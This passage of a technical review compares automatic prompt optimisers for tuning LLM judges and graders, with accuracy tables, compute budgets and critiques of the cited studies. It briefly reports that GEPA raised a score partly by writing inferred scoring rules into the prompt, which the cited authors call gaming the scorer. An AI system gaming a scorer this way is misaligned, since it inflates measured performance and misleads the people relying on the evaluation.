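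GradeOpt also looks for revealing errors instead of relying entirely on random samples. It divides the probability that the judge gave to the likeliest wrong score by the probability it gave to the right one. A judge that gives 0.90 to a wrong score and 0.05 to the right score has a ratio of 18, which marks a confident mistake. Half of the next batch consists of answers similar to those with the highest ratios. (The paper's printed formula uses logarithms of the probabilities. These are negative, so the formula would rank confident mistakes lowest. An implementation should use the probabilities themselves.)

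In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4o was both the judge and the optimiser model. On eight questions for maths teachers, average accuracy was 0.67 with the experts' guidelines, 0.80 with APO and 0.83 with GradeOpt, which was ahead on every question. On 11 school science items, GradeOpt led APO on seven and tied on four, but six of the seven leads were only 0.02, or one answer in a test set of about 50. Most of the improvement therefore came with APO, and GradeOpt's refinements added a little.

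Some items had very uneven labels. On one science item, 227 of the 252 answers had the same grade, so a judge that always gave that grade would have had an accuracy of 0.90. GradeOpt's judge had an accuracy of 0.78 and a kappa of 0.17.

Protecting the experts' rubric makes sense if the rubric is sound, but it can also preserve the rubric's faults. *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring* (2026) reports that on four of ten short-answer items, a judge with the expert rubric agreed less with human scores than a judge with no rubric. Most of the optimised rubrics beat the expert ones, with a median gain of 7.7% in quadratic weighted kappa. *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading* (2026) describes a later optimiser that writes separate rules for each pair of scores that the judge confuses.

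### GEPA: keeping prompts that succeed on different examples

APO keeps the four prompts with the best overall scores. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also keeps a prompt with a mediocre overall score if it does best on particular examples, because it may contain a rule that the leading prompt lacks. The name refers to genetic search and the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option dominates. One prompt dominates another if it does at least as well on every example and better on at least one.

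```
pool = [starting prompt], scored on every validation example
repeat until the budget runs out:
    for each validation example:
        find the prompts in pool that do best on it (ties count)
    remove prompts that another prompt dominates
    parent = random choice among the rest, weighted by the number
             of examples on which each is among the best
    batch  = a few random training examples
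    run the judge on batch with parent; record its answers,
             explanations, scores and any written feedback
    child  = optimiser model's rewrite of parent, given this record
    if child scores higher than parent on batch:
        score child on every validation example
        add child to pool
return the prompt in pool with the highest average validation score
```

Testing each rewrite on the small batch first takes little compute and keeps bad rewrites from reaching the full validation set. If the raters wrote down reasons for their labels, the feedback can include them, which is useful for a judge. GEPA can also merge two existing candidates into a new one, though this is meant mainly for systems with several prompts.

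Prompts C and D from the earlier sections scored 77 and 83 on the shop's 100 replies. Suppose they are the only prompts left and both misjudge the same five replies. D is then among the best on 88 replies, the 83 it gets right plus the five that both get wrong, and C is among the best on 82. GEPA would therefore choose C as the parent 48% of the time (82/170), and the next rewrite might keep C's demand for concrete information while accepting "Yes, you can". With pass-or-fail verdicts, prompts tie on most examples, so the selection weights barely favour the better prompt.

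Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks, including maths problems, questions that need several searches, and following instructions, but none involved matching human ratings. GEPA beat DSPy's MIPROv2 optimiser by over 10%. It also beat a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights, by 6% on average and with up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

### APO against GradeOpt and GEPA

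Pu and colleagues used three datasets. EIR contains short answers by teachers, with scores from 0 to 3 or 0 to 4 and 139 test answers. ASAP 2.0 contains student essays, with scores from 1 to 6 and 2,596 test essays. The third dataset was one question from the short-answer collection ASAP-SAS, with scores from 0 to 3 and 251 test answers. All methods started from the same rubric, and the main comparison used five rounds and three random seeds. The table gives the percentage of answers scored exactly right.

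| Judge | Dataset | Original rubric | With examples | APO | GradeOpt | GEPA | RubricWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | EIR | 55.4 | 57.1 | 61.4 | 54.2 | 58.9 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ASAP 2.0 | 12.5 | 9.4 | 15.5 | 10.5 | 13.1 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ASAP-SAS | 2.0 | 19.9 | 21.5 | 33.1 | 16.4 | 29.5 |
| QwQ-32B | EIR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 75.3 | 70.1 | 72.1 | 73.9 |
| QwQ-32B | ASAP 2.0 | 22.2 | 18.3 | 31.4 | 28.6 | 26.8 | 38.9 |
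| QwQ-32B | ASAP-SAS | 14.2 | 25.4 | 26.8 | 33.5 | 22.1 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | EIR | 73.4 | 74.9 | 77.3 | 82.9 | 75.6 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | ASAP 2.0 | 18.2 | 14.4 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 21.3 | 46.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | ASAP-SAS | 7.8 | 23.1 | 27.6 | 35.2 | 21.4 | 39.2 |

APO beat GEPA in all nine rows, by 3.7 points on average, and it also led in every row on macro-F1 and quadratic weighted kappa. GradeOpt beat APO in four rows, including all three for ASAP-SAS.

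However, many of these judges performed too poorly to use. Guessing at random among four scores would give an accuracy of 25% on ASAP-SAS, but Llama reached only 1.99% with the original rubric, or about five answers out of 251. A grader that had just misunderstood the question would rarely do so badly. More likely, the program could not read most of the scores, or the judge used the wrong scale. Adding worked examples raised Llama's accuracy to 19.9%, but its quadratic weighted kappa stayed near zero, so the examples may have corrected the format without improving the grading. Some of the optimisers' gains could also come from corrected formatting.

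Even after optimisation with APO or GEPA, the judges did worse on these two public datasets than a judge that always gives the most common score. That judge would be right 31.5% of the time on ASAP-SAS and 36.7% on the essays, based on the published score counts. The judges were reasonably good only on EIR, where APO led GEPA by 1.7 to 3.3 points, or two to five answers out of 139.

As in the image comparison, the optimisers may have tried very different numbers of prompts in five rounds. Pu and colleagues report that each baseline used its own search procedure, but not how many prompts or judge calls each one used. If five rounds meant five GEPA cycles, GEPA had little chance to build up a varied pool of prompts.

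On ASAP-SAS, one of the two public datasets, adding worked examples to the original rubric helped all three judges, and GradeOpt beat APO with all three. On the other dataset, the essays, adding examples made all three judges worse, and GradeOpt lost to APO with all three. Because GradeOpt's rules include examples taken from errors, this pattern suggests that the examples accounted for part of the difference between GradeOpt and APO, though Pu and colleagues did not test GradeOpt without them.

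### How RubricWorld chooses an edit

RubricWorld scored highest in 20 of 27 comparisons, counting three measures for each row of the table. In each round, the optimiser model proposes five edits aimed at one kind of error, such as essays that receive a 4 but deserve a 3. A small statistical model uses the measured effects of earlier edits to predict how many errors each proposal would correct and how many it would introduce. The judge tests only the most promising edit, and a fresh set of labelled answers then determines whether it becomes part of the rubric.

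The prediction step seems to help. On the essays, the three judges' average accuracy was 40.2% with the full method and 27.3% when the program measured the candidates' effects directly instead of predicting them.

But the reported acceptance rule is hard to reconcile with the gains. An edit needs statistical evidence that it corrects at least 80% of the errors it targets. On the essays with GPT-5 mini, the selected edits corrected only 16.2% on average. Very few should have passed, yet accuracy rose from 18.2% to 46.7% in five rounds. Until someone explains this, RubricWorld's lead is weaker evidence than the size of the gains suggests.

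### Cost and error on chatbot replies

The November 2026 study by Kleinkop and colleagues is useful because it measured cost as well as agreement, although it did not test OPRO, APO or TextGrad. The judges, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 4, rated conversations between shop customers and chatbots from 1 to 5, in streams of 500 conversation turns. GPT-5.4 was the optimiser model. The program updated the judge prompt after items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, using only labels from earlier in the stream.

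The study compared 23 configurations of these methods, used alone or in sequence:

- GEPA.
- SIMBA, a DSPy optimiser that adds a rule or changes the worked examples at each step.
- Rubric Synthesis, in which the optimiser model writes six new rubrics and six revisions of the current one. The program keeps the best of these or the current rubric.
- Example selection, which leaves the instructions alone and searches for a good set of up to 16 labelled examples. There were two versions with different search algorithms.

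With the GPT judge, SIMBA followed by Rubric Synthesis had the lowest mean absolute error, about 0.48 points. With Gemma, a medium-sized SIMBA run had the lowest error, 0.50 points, and used 18.7 million tokens. A larger SIMBA run used 26.3 million tokens and did no better.

A configuration is a sensible choice only if no other achieves the same or lower error with fewer tokens. Only two of the 23 configurations met this condition with both judges. They were the small and medium versions of Rubric Synthesis, a much simpler method than GEPA or SIMBA. Each configuration had only three runs per judge, so Kleinkop and colleagues treat the result as a screening, not a ranking.

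The small version of GEPA could use at most five judge calls per validation example, with up to 40 examples. Scoring the starting prompt took one fifth of those calls, and comparing each rewrite with its parent took 32 calls. This left room for at most five rewrites, and fewer if any went on to be scored on the full validation set.

### When the scores shift

Kleinkop and colleagues then built streams in which the mix of human scores changed abruptly after item 214. For one of the three types of stream, the next table shows the percentage reduction in median error compared with the starting prompt. A negative number means that optimisation made the judge worse.

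| Judge | Optimiser | Before the shift | Just after | After the next update | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Rubric Synthesis (medium) | 55 | −78 | −106 | 36 |
| GPT | GEPA | 46 | −9 | −10 | 27 |
| GPT | GEPA, then example selection | 57 | 14 | 24 | 19 |
| Gemma | Example selection | 43 | 24 | 34 | 50 |
| Gemma | SIMBA (medium) | 53 | 29 | 47 | 52 |

Rubric Synthesis more than halved the GPT judge's error before the shift, but after the shift the error was more than twice that of the starting prompt. On another type of stream, no configuration's median was worse than the starting prompt after the shift, so the damage depends on how the scores change.

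The update after item 265 made the Rubric Synthesis prompt worse, probably because of how the program divided its data. By default, it wrote new prompts from the examples that had arrived since the last update and chose between them using the batch before that. At item 265, it chose using items 96 to 163, which all came from before the shift, so it was still selecting prompts for the old mix of scores. Only the final update, after item 417, used any newer examples to choose between prompts.

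Updating as soon as errors rise can limit the damage. On a third type of stream, the program started an update whenever the average error over the last 20 items reached 0.4. Compared with the fixed schedule, this reduced the GPT judge's overall error from 0.53 to 0.47 with Rubric Synthesis and from 0.59 to 0.49 with GEPA. Elsewhere, the paper gives GEPA's error on the fixed schedule as 0.55, which would make its gain smaller. This approach needs human labels quickly. In the experiments, every item's label was available immediately, which few companies could manage.

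GradeOpt also lost much of its advantage on new data. Chu and colleagues tested two of their optimised guidelines, each on over 1,200 new answers from teachers across the United States. For the first question, accuracy fell from 0.92 on the original test set to 0.70 on the new answers, compared with 0.67 using the experts' guidelines. Optimising further with 100 of the new answers raised GradeOpt's accuracy to 0.78. For the second question, accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.82, still above the 0.75 achieved with the experts' guidelines.

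### Instructions or examples

The bank study by Jang and Silavong compared rewriting the instructions with adding worked examples. They used four datasets of 100 to 1,250 items and five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. Their own method, DPFS, draws ten sets of eight human-labelled examples, each with roughly the same mix of scores as the full data. It keeps the instructions unchanged and adds the set on which the judge does worst.

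The table gives the average agreement across the study's 11 quality measures, calculated for this report from the published scores. Each average combines F1 scores and correlations, so only the differences between rows are meaningful.

| Change to the prompt | DSPy | AdalFlow (TextGrad) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| New instructions | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| New instructions, with human-labelled and generated examples | 0.44 | 0.44 |
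| DPFS examples only | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| New instructions and DPFS examples | 0.52 | 0.46 |

In both libraries, DPFS improved agreement more than new instructions did, and combining the two methods worked best. DPFS was also 2.2 times faster than DSPy's optimiser and 5.1 times faster than AdalFlow's. Jang and Silavong report an average gain of 64% for the combined method, but very low starting scores inflate this figure. On one measure, a rise in correlation from 0.045 to 0.261 counts as a gain of 480%.

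DSPy's lead over AdalFlow depends on the measure of agreement. When Jang and Silavong instead compared the distributions of the judge's scores and the human scores, AdalFlow usually did best. On JudgeBench, a public benchmark for choosing the better of two answers, new instructions left accuracy unchanged at 46.5%, while DPFS raised it to 50.9%. The JudgeBench training sets had only 6 to 30 examples per subject.

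### GEPA against an expert's prompt

Most of these studies start with a basic prompt, so they do not show whether an optimiser can replace a skilled prompt writer. *To Write or to Automate Linguistic Prompts, That Is the Question* (Sánchez-Torrón, Akselrod and Rauchwerk, 2026) tested this at Smartling, a translation company. The judges had to decide whether a translation contained an error and identify its type and severity. GEPA started from a minimal prompt rather than the expert's and ran in its lightest mode. The test set had 1,250 translations from English into six languages.

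The table shows F1 for detecting errors and for naming their type, with one judge call doing both.

| Judge | Detection: minimal | Detection: GEPA | Detection: expert | Type: GEPA | Type: expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
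| Qwen3 8B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The expert's prompt was better than GEPA's prompts at detecting errors with all five models, significantly so with three. GEPA's prompts were better at naming the type of error with four of the models. With GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen, GEPA's prompts were worse at detection than the minimal prompt, although GEPA's objective gave no credit when detection was wrong.

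None of these judges was very good. About 65% of the translations contained errors, so if the detection score is the usual F1 for the "error" class, a judge that flagged every translation would have scored about 0.79. The correlation between the judges' overall quality scores and the human ones did not exceed 0.25 with any prompt, so neither the expert nor GEPA produced a judge that could reliably tell better translations from worse ones.

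### Which rankings repeat

APO improved on basic prompts most consistently. It did so in every row of Pu and colleagues' accuracy table and on all eight of Chu and colleagues' questions for teachers. GradeOpt and GEPA usually improved on their starting prompts, but GradeOpt made Llama less accurate on two of three datasets, and GEPA's prompts for detecting translation errors were worse than the starting prompts with two of five models.

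GradeOpt's lead over APO has been only partly replicated. It beat APO on every question for teachers in 2024, but on the similar answers in EIR it won with only one of three judges. The second study, RubricWorld, isn't independent of the first, because three of its four authors had also worked on GradeOpt. APO's lead over GEPA comes from one study, which had many unusable judges and didn't report how many prompts each method tried.

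None of these text comparisons includes OPRO. The bank study and Darshan and Divekar's work on judging summaries both include TextGrad, but neither compares it with APO. There is therefore no evidence on whether the ranking found with images also holds for text.

The effect of worked examples also varied between studies. They helped most of the bank's judges but made all three essay graders worse. However, studies repeatedly find that the best optimiser depends on the judge. On EIR, GradeOpt was the weakest of the three established optimisers with Llama and the strongest with GPT-5 mini. In the shift experiments, example selection was the least accurate of the six methods with the GPT judge but among the steadiest with Gemma.

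## Choosing the judge, the optimiser model and the starting prompt

The choice of judge, optimiser model or starting prompt can change which optimisation method performs best. The judge limits how much a better prompt can achieve. The optimiser model affects how well each method can use the information it receives, and the starting prompt determines how much of the improvement is easy to achieve.

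### The judge

In Pan and colleagues' study, TextGrad beat OPRO at detecting unsafe images with one judge and lost to it with another. A larger study, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, October 2026), shows how much the ranking of optimisers can change from one model to another. It tested six optimisers, none of them OPRO, APO or TextGrad, on eight models in 141 runs. The models had to solve chess puzzles, which is not a judging task. Every run began with the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move", and Gemini 3.5 Flash was the optimiser model for every method that needed one. The table gives the percentage of 559 test puzzles solved, averaged over three runs, for three of the six optimisers.

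| Model | Starting prompt | GEPA | SIMBA | Random search for examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 9.3 | not applicable | 8.8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 10.4 | 9.4 | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 | 11.4 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 16.3 | 15.0 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 27.0 | 33.9 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 31.5 | no new prompt | no new prompt |
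| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.2 | 32.7 | 30.6 |

GEPA was the best of the six optimisers for four models and the worst for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Half of the models improved significantly with at least one optimiser. Lesort and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, but they found 14 significant gains, when chance alone would produce about two.

No optimiser raised the average for GPT-5.6 Luna, and one that only adds worked examples lowered it to 23.2%. Luna wrote over 1,500 tokens per answer and Muse Spark over 8,000, while the other models that generate text wrote 12 to 15. Models that reason at length may already do much of what a better prompt would ask for. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered briefly and did not improve significantly either.

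A team should therefore compare optimisers on the judge it intends to use, not on a cheaper substitute. How well a prompt works also depends on the model. When Lesort and colleagues moved each model's best prompt to other models, accuracy rose in 31 of 49 cases and fell in 16. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, a 2026 study of grammar correction, Qwen3-8B scored 50.7 before optimisation, 52.3 with a prompt tuned for it and 23.6 with one tuned for Gemini.

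### No gain on frontier models?

A stronger judge may leave less for an optimiser to improve. Yang and Li, in *Compile as Hypothesis* (November 2026), reported no significant gain from structured prompt search on frontier reasoning models. Structured search chooses among fixed components, such as a role, examples and output rules. Free rewriting did not help qwen3.8-flash either; GEPA changed its score on a financial-analysis task by 0.002, within the noise.

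None of their eight tasks involved judging. They included maths questions, science questions and extracting data from contracts, and a program checked the answers. Most of the experiments were also small, with 20 test examples and a search budget of eight, and one maths benchmark left no room for improvement because the model solved all 60 problems. The result on 190 difficult science questions is more convincing. In that experiment, GEPA made 28 attempts to improve the prompt and accepted none of the rewrites.

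The one clear exception was GPT-6 on the financial task, where GEPA raised the score from 0.704 to 0.844 (the paper also gives the final score as 0.891). GEPA had inferred some of the scoring rules from its feedback and written them into the prompt. Removing them lowered the score by 0.035, and Yang and Li attribute that part of the gain to gaming the scorer. In judge tuning, however, the aim is to infer the raters' unstated rules, so this part of the result is mildly encouraging.

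Yang and Li argue that a prompt can correct a misunderstanding of the format or instructions, but can't supply missing knowledge or raise an output limit that cuts answers short. By this account, optimisation could help the shop's judge, which lacks only a rule, but would do little for a judge that doesn't know enough law to recognise a wrong legal answer. Reading a few dozen errors before the comparison should show whether misunderstood instructions or missing knowledge is the more common problem.

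Prompt optimisation can still help strong models where they make correctable errors. *GFlowPO* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, now an old model, on six reasoning tasks chosen because the model had room to improve on them. Average accuracy was 71.2% with hand-written prompts and 76.8% with GEPA's prompts.

Keeping the judge the same throughout a comparison can be hard when a provider hosts it. Yang and Li found that a commercial gateway had silently substituted another model during outages, affecting five of their results. On another occasion, the same prompt's score fell from 0.873 to 0.650 within 48 hours. It helps to record the model name returned with every call and to rescore the starting prompt on the same day as the optimised ones.

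### Which model should write the prompts?

The simplest choice of optimiser is the model already used as the judge. This needs no second provider, and any improvement comes without help from a more capable model. But the optimiser then shares the judge's blind spots. A model that wrongly passes a warm but empty reply may also be poor at explaining why human raters failed it.

A stronger optimiser model should be better at explaining errors, and it is often affordable because optimisers usually call it much less often than the judge. In September 2026, Liu, Tang and colleagues measured the effect of the choice of optimiser model in *ESPO*. In their method, also called ESPO, this model sorts all the training errors into three to seven patterns and then writes new prompts using four strategies. ESPO chooses the prompt that wins most often across repeated resamples of the validation examples.

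The experiment compared ESPO with GEPA, MIPROv2 and COPRO, a DSPy optimiser that, like OPRO, relies on scores alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the questions throughout. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks with two optimiser models.

| Optimiser | Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the prompts | Qwen2.5-32B writes the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| COPRO | 50.9 | 46.0 |
| MIPROv2 | 44.0 | 40.0 |
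| GEPA | 70.9 | 63.5 |
| ESPO | 74.7 | 67.8 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but every method in a comparison must still share an optimiser model. If ESPO had used Qwen and GEPA had used Claude, GEPA would have beaten ESPO by three points. Some studies control for this. Shi and colleagues gave OPRO and APO the same reasoning model, the same starting prompt and about 300 candidate prompts each, and *PrefPO* (2026) used GPT-5 for both GEPA and TextGrad.

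A stronger optimiser model does not always help. In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) replaced GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-4.1 as the optimiser model on three tasks, including writing customer-support replies. Across five versions of their search, the change in average accuracy ranged from −0.069 to +0.002. The tasks mostly required copying label names and company policies from the feedback into the prompt, which the smaller model could already do. In *P^2O* (2026), prompts written by a much stronger optimiser model scored 24.4% on average on hard maths problems, compared with 16.2% for prompts written by the model being trained. However, training with the stronger model's prompts left the model 6.3 points less accurate than training with its own.

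An optimiser model from another family might identify the judge's assumptions, but it might also write instructions that the judge interprets differently. The ESPO experiment doesn't show whether changing family helps, because the Qwen model was also weaker than the Claude model it replaced. A proper test would compare two optimiser models of similar ability, one from the judge's family and one from another.

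### How a shared model can favour one method

Using the same optimiser model for every method can still favour some methods over others, because they need different abilities. OPRO needs a model that can work out from a list of scores what the better prompts have in common, while APO and TextGrad need one that can diagnose errors. In the experiments by Nie and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4 could make progress from scores alone but GPT-3.5 often could not, so a weak optimiser model might disadvantage OPRO in particular.

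The value of feedback also varies between models. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), four models proposed patterns to explain games. In some runs the models received full feedback, and in others they saw only their earlier proposals, with roughly the same number of tokens. Feedback improved the average results of Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.2 but made almost no difference to the other two. Each condition had only three runs, and one of GLM-5.2's runs without feedback used 23% fewer tokens than intended.

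Written feedback can be worse than none. *MoMHa* (2026) describes an optimiser for the software that surrounds a language model. Its best accuracy on a classification task was 41.0% when the optimiser model received only scores, 34.9% when it also received written summaries, and 57.0% when it received full records of each example. This is probably because the summaries left out which step had failed. TextGrad could have a similar problem if its optimiser model writes vague comments, since later requests build on them.

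The wording of the requests to the optimiser model also affects accuracy. Yang and Shi compared GEPA with a simple loop that repeatedly rewrites the best prompt so far. On a task that involved sorting banking queries into 12 categories whose names appeared only in the feedback, GEPA reached an accuracy of 0.664 and the simple loop 0.372. GEPA's standard request includes an instruction to copy task-specific facts into the prompt, and adding a sentence with this instruction to the simple loop raised its accuracy to 0.856. On a translation task whose starting prompt already listed every label, the same sentence lowered accuracy from 0.653 to 0.592. A comparison of OPRO, APO and TextGrad should therefore use the same task description and general advice for all three.

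### A crossed design

A crossed design tests every optimiser with every optimiser model, so it can reveal whether the ranking depends on the model. For the shop, the results might look like this (the test accuracies are invented):

| Method | Judge's own model | Stronger model, same family | Stronger model, other family |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO | 73 | 82 | 81 |
| APO | 79 | 81 | 80 |
| TextGrad | 78 | 82 | 84 |
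| One rewrite, no errors shown | 72 | 77 | 78 |

The starting prompt scores 70 and a careful human-written rubric scores 80. Neither score depends on the optimiser model, so each prompt needs testing only once. All cells use the same judge, starting prompt, data and budget, and each shows the average of several runs.

To see whether the choice between APO and OPRO depends on the model, compare APO's lead with models $A$ and $B$:

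$$I = (\text{APO}_A - \text{OPRO}_A) - (\text{APO}_B - \text{OPRO}_B)$$

If $I$ is near zero, one method's lead over the other is about the same with both models. APO's lead is 6 points in the first column of the table and −1 point in the second, so $I$ is 7. Researchers who used only the judge's own model would conclude that APO's criticisms were valuable, while those who used only the stronger model from the same family would see no benefit.

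Yang and Shi used a crossed design, with ten runs in each cell, to vary what the optimiser model saw and whether each rewrite began from the starting prompt or from the best prompt so far. When every rewrite began from the starting prompt, showing the optimiser model a summary of all errors instead of the first four errors raised average accuracy by 0.156. When rewrites built on the best prompt so far, the summary made no significant difference (−0.018). Testing only one of these conditions would have given a misleading impression of how useful the summary was.

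Running every test in the shop's table is expensive. A team with less money could test only the optimiser model it expects to use and one that is clearly stronger or weaker. If it can afford to test just one, its conclusion applies only to that model.

### Weak and strong starting prompts

Liu, Tang and colleagues also ran every optimiser from two different starting prompts. For the weak start, they took the worst of several poor prompts for each task. One told the model to lean towards "negative" when classifying tweets, and another was "Refuse to answer". The strong prompts defined the task and the output format and warned of one or two known pitfalls, much as a competent person might after studying the task briefly. Average accuracies on the seven benchmarks were:

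| Optimiser | Weak start | Strong start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1 | 62.6 |
| COPRO | 50.9 | 65.9 |
| MIPROv2 | 44.0 | 65.2 |
| GEPA | 70.9 | 71.1 |
| ESPO | 74.7 | 75.9 |

GEPA reached practically the same final accuracy from weak and strong starting prompts, but it gained 40 points from the weak ones and under 9 from the strong ones. A large reported gain may therefore reflect the starting prompt more than the optimiser. The differences between methods were also smaller with strong starting prompts, where MIPROv2 trailed GEPA by 6 points, compared with 27 from the weak ones.

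On tweet sentiment, the task most like judging, ESPO led MIPROv2 by 0.4 points from the weak starting prompt but trailed it by 2 points from the strong one. A better starting prompt can also lead to a worse final prompt. On a task that required replies to protect private information, GEPA reached 58.8% from "Refuse to answer" but failed to improve a strong prompt that scored 48.2%.

Some of the study's figures are hard to explain. The main results are supposed to be from single runs on 500 test questions, but ESPO's 94.52% on a multiple-choice benchmark would mean 472.6 correct answers. In a further experiment with four other models, GEPA's final prompts were exactly the same length for three of the models on five of the seven benchmarks, although each run supposedly started from scratch. These problems cast more doubt on ESPO's lead of about four points than on the much larger effect of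 the starting prompt.

### Baselines for a one-line start

A one-line prompt omits details that almost anyone would include, and the optimiser gets credit for adding them even if it learned nothing from the labels. When Yang and Shi tested rewriting without any feedback, the best of several rewrites raised accuracy from 75% to 100% on converting dates, and from 21% to 74% on a program for reading file sizes. Accuracy stayed at 0% on sending support tickets to the right queue, because the optimiser model wasn't given the queue names. The raters' unwritten rules are similar, since they can only be learned from the labels or the raters.

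Asking the optimiser model for a single rewrite shows how much it can contribute from general knowledge. This baseline should use the same optimiser model and task description as the other methods, but no labelled errors. The request has to ask for a better prompt, not just a different wording. Melcer and colleagues found no significant gain on any dataset when they asked only for a rephrasing, whereas the improvement requests described earlier helped on some. A second version could include one set of errors to show whether repeated rounds improve on a single correction.

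With the human rubric, the team can test a more practical question: whether the optimiser improves on what they would otherwise use. The rubric's writer should have access to the raters' guidelines and the same training examples as the optimisers, but not the test set. In the translation study described earlier, an expert's prompt detected errors better than GEPA's with all five judges. Even a stock phrase can do as well as an optimised prompt. On the medical exam questions used by Shi and colleagues, "Let's think step by step" scored 85.75%, slightly above OPRO and APO at 85.5%.

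In the second column of the shop's table, APO scores 11 points higher than the one-line prompt, 4 higher than the single rewrite and only 1 higher than the human rubric. The shop could also start all three optimisers from the human rubric to test directly whether any of them can improve a prompt that is already good.

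## Setting the iteration budget and the error set

A comparison is unfair if one optimiser can try many more prompts than another, even with the same judge, optimiser model and starting prompt. In their image study, Pan and colleagues limited every method to five rounds and ten errors per update. Equal limits can still favour one method, because a round of OPRO can use over ten times as many judge calls as a round of TextGrad, and ten errors per update may suit one optimiser better than another.

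### What one round costs

The number of judge calls in a round, $J$, follows from each optimiser's settings:

$$
\begin{aligned}
J_{\text{OPRO}} &= k\,n && k \text{ new prompts, each scored on } n \text{ examples}\\
J_{\text{APO}} &= w\,(m + s\,e) && w \text{ prompts in the beam, each judging } m \text{ examples and}\\
& && \text{producing } s \text{ new prompts, scored on } e \text{ examples each}\\
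J_{\text{TextGrad}} &= b + v && \text{a batch of } b \text{ examples, then } v \text{ validation examples}
\end{aligned}
$$

Calls to the optimiser model need to be counted separately. OPRO makes one call for each new prompt. TextGrad makes $2b + 1$: $b$ to comment on the answers, $b$ to comment on the prompt once per answer, and one to write the new prompt. APO makes 13 for each group of errors: one to request criticisms, four for rewrites and eight for paraphrases.

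Suppose the shop runs each optimiser for five rounds. OPRO scores eight candidates per round on 100 replies. TextGrad uses batches of ten and checks each new prompt on 50 replies. APO uses the settings of Pryzant and colleagues, with 25 examples per candidate and one group of errors per prompt. Its first round takes less compute than its later rounds because the beam contains only the starting prompt.

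| | OPRO | APO | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge calls in a round | 800 | 264, then 1,056 | 60 |
| Judge calls in five rounds | 4,000 | 4,488 | 300 |
| Optimiser-model calls in five rounds | 40 | 221 | 105 |
| New prompts tested | 40 | 136 | 5 |

Scoring the starting prompt adds 100 judge calls for OPRO and 50 for TextGrad. APO's total would be 2,720 judge calls with 12 examples per candidate and 7,888 with 50. Evaluating its four surviving prompts on 50 examples after each round would add another 1,000. APO's optimiser-model calls could be about four times as high, because the shop's judge would make around 19 mistakes on a minibatch of 64, enough for four full groups.

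With 300 judge calls, APO could finish only one round and OPRO less than half of one. With 4,000, TextGrad could run about 65 rounds. A study that stops all three after five rounds therefore gives TextGrad far fewer judge calls than APO or OPRO.

### Rounds, calls, tokens, money or labels

Every way of limiting a run leaves something unequal:

| Limit | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Rounds | Prompts tested and calls made in each round |
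| Judge calls | Calls to the optimiser model, and the length of each call |
| Tokens | The price of a token, which depends on the model |
| Money | The number of labels, and prices when someone repeats the study |
| Human labels | How many calls an optimiser makes on the same labels |

If a judge call costs \$0.0001 and a call to a stronger optimiser model costs \$0.01, the five rounds above would cost \$0.80 with OPRO, \$1.08 with TextGrad and \$2.66 with APO. TextGrad makes under a tenth of OPRO's judge calls but costs more because it calls the optimiser model more often. If both models cost the same per call, TextGrad would be by far the cheapest.

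Calls also vary in length. An optimiser that produces long rubrics makes every later judge call more expensive, including those made once the judge is in use. This is one reason to count tokens, as Kleinkop and colleagues did for their chatbot judges.

Labels may cost more than everything else. At an invented price of \$0.50 per label, the 150 labelled replies the shop might need for training and validation would cost \$75. All the optimisers in a comparison should therefore get the same labelled examples. Beyond that, a spending limit is the most useful kind for a team choosing an optimiser for its own judge. A published comparison should also report both kinds of calls and the number of tokens, so readers can apply their own prices.

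### What 250 calls can buy

OPRO and APO normally need thousands of judge calls. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, tested what happens with only 250. Their October 2026 study introduced BudgetAPO, an optimiser for small budgets. (The "APO" in its name refers to automatic prompt optimisation in general.)

BudgetAPO first runs the starting prompt on 16 examples to measure how much the scores vary between examples. It uses their standard deviation $\sigma$ to decide how many examples, $s$, to score each prompt on:

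$$s = \left(\frac{\sigma}{0.10}\right)^2, \qquad \text{rounds} = \left\lfloor \frac{250 - 16 - s}{2s} \right\rfloor$$

The target standard error in the formula is 0.10, and the program keeps the sample size $s$ between 10 and 30. It then draws one fixed sample of $s$ examples. In each round, the optimiser model receives up to three failed examples from the sample and writes two new prompts. A new prompt replaces the current one only if it scores higher on the same sample.

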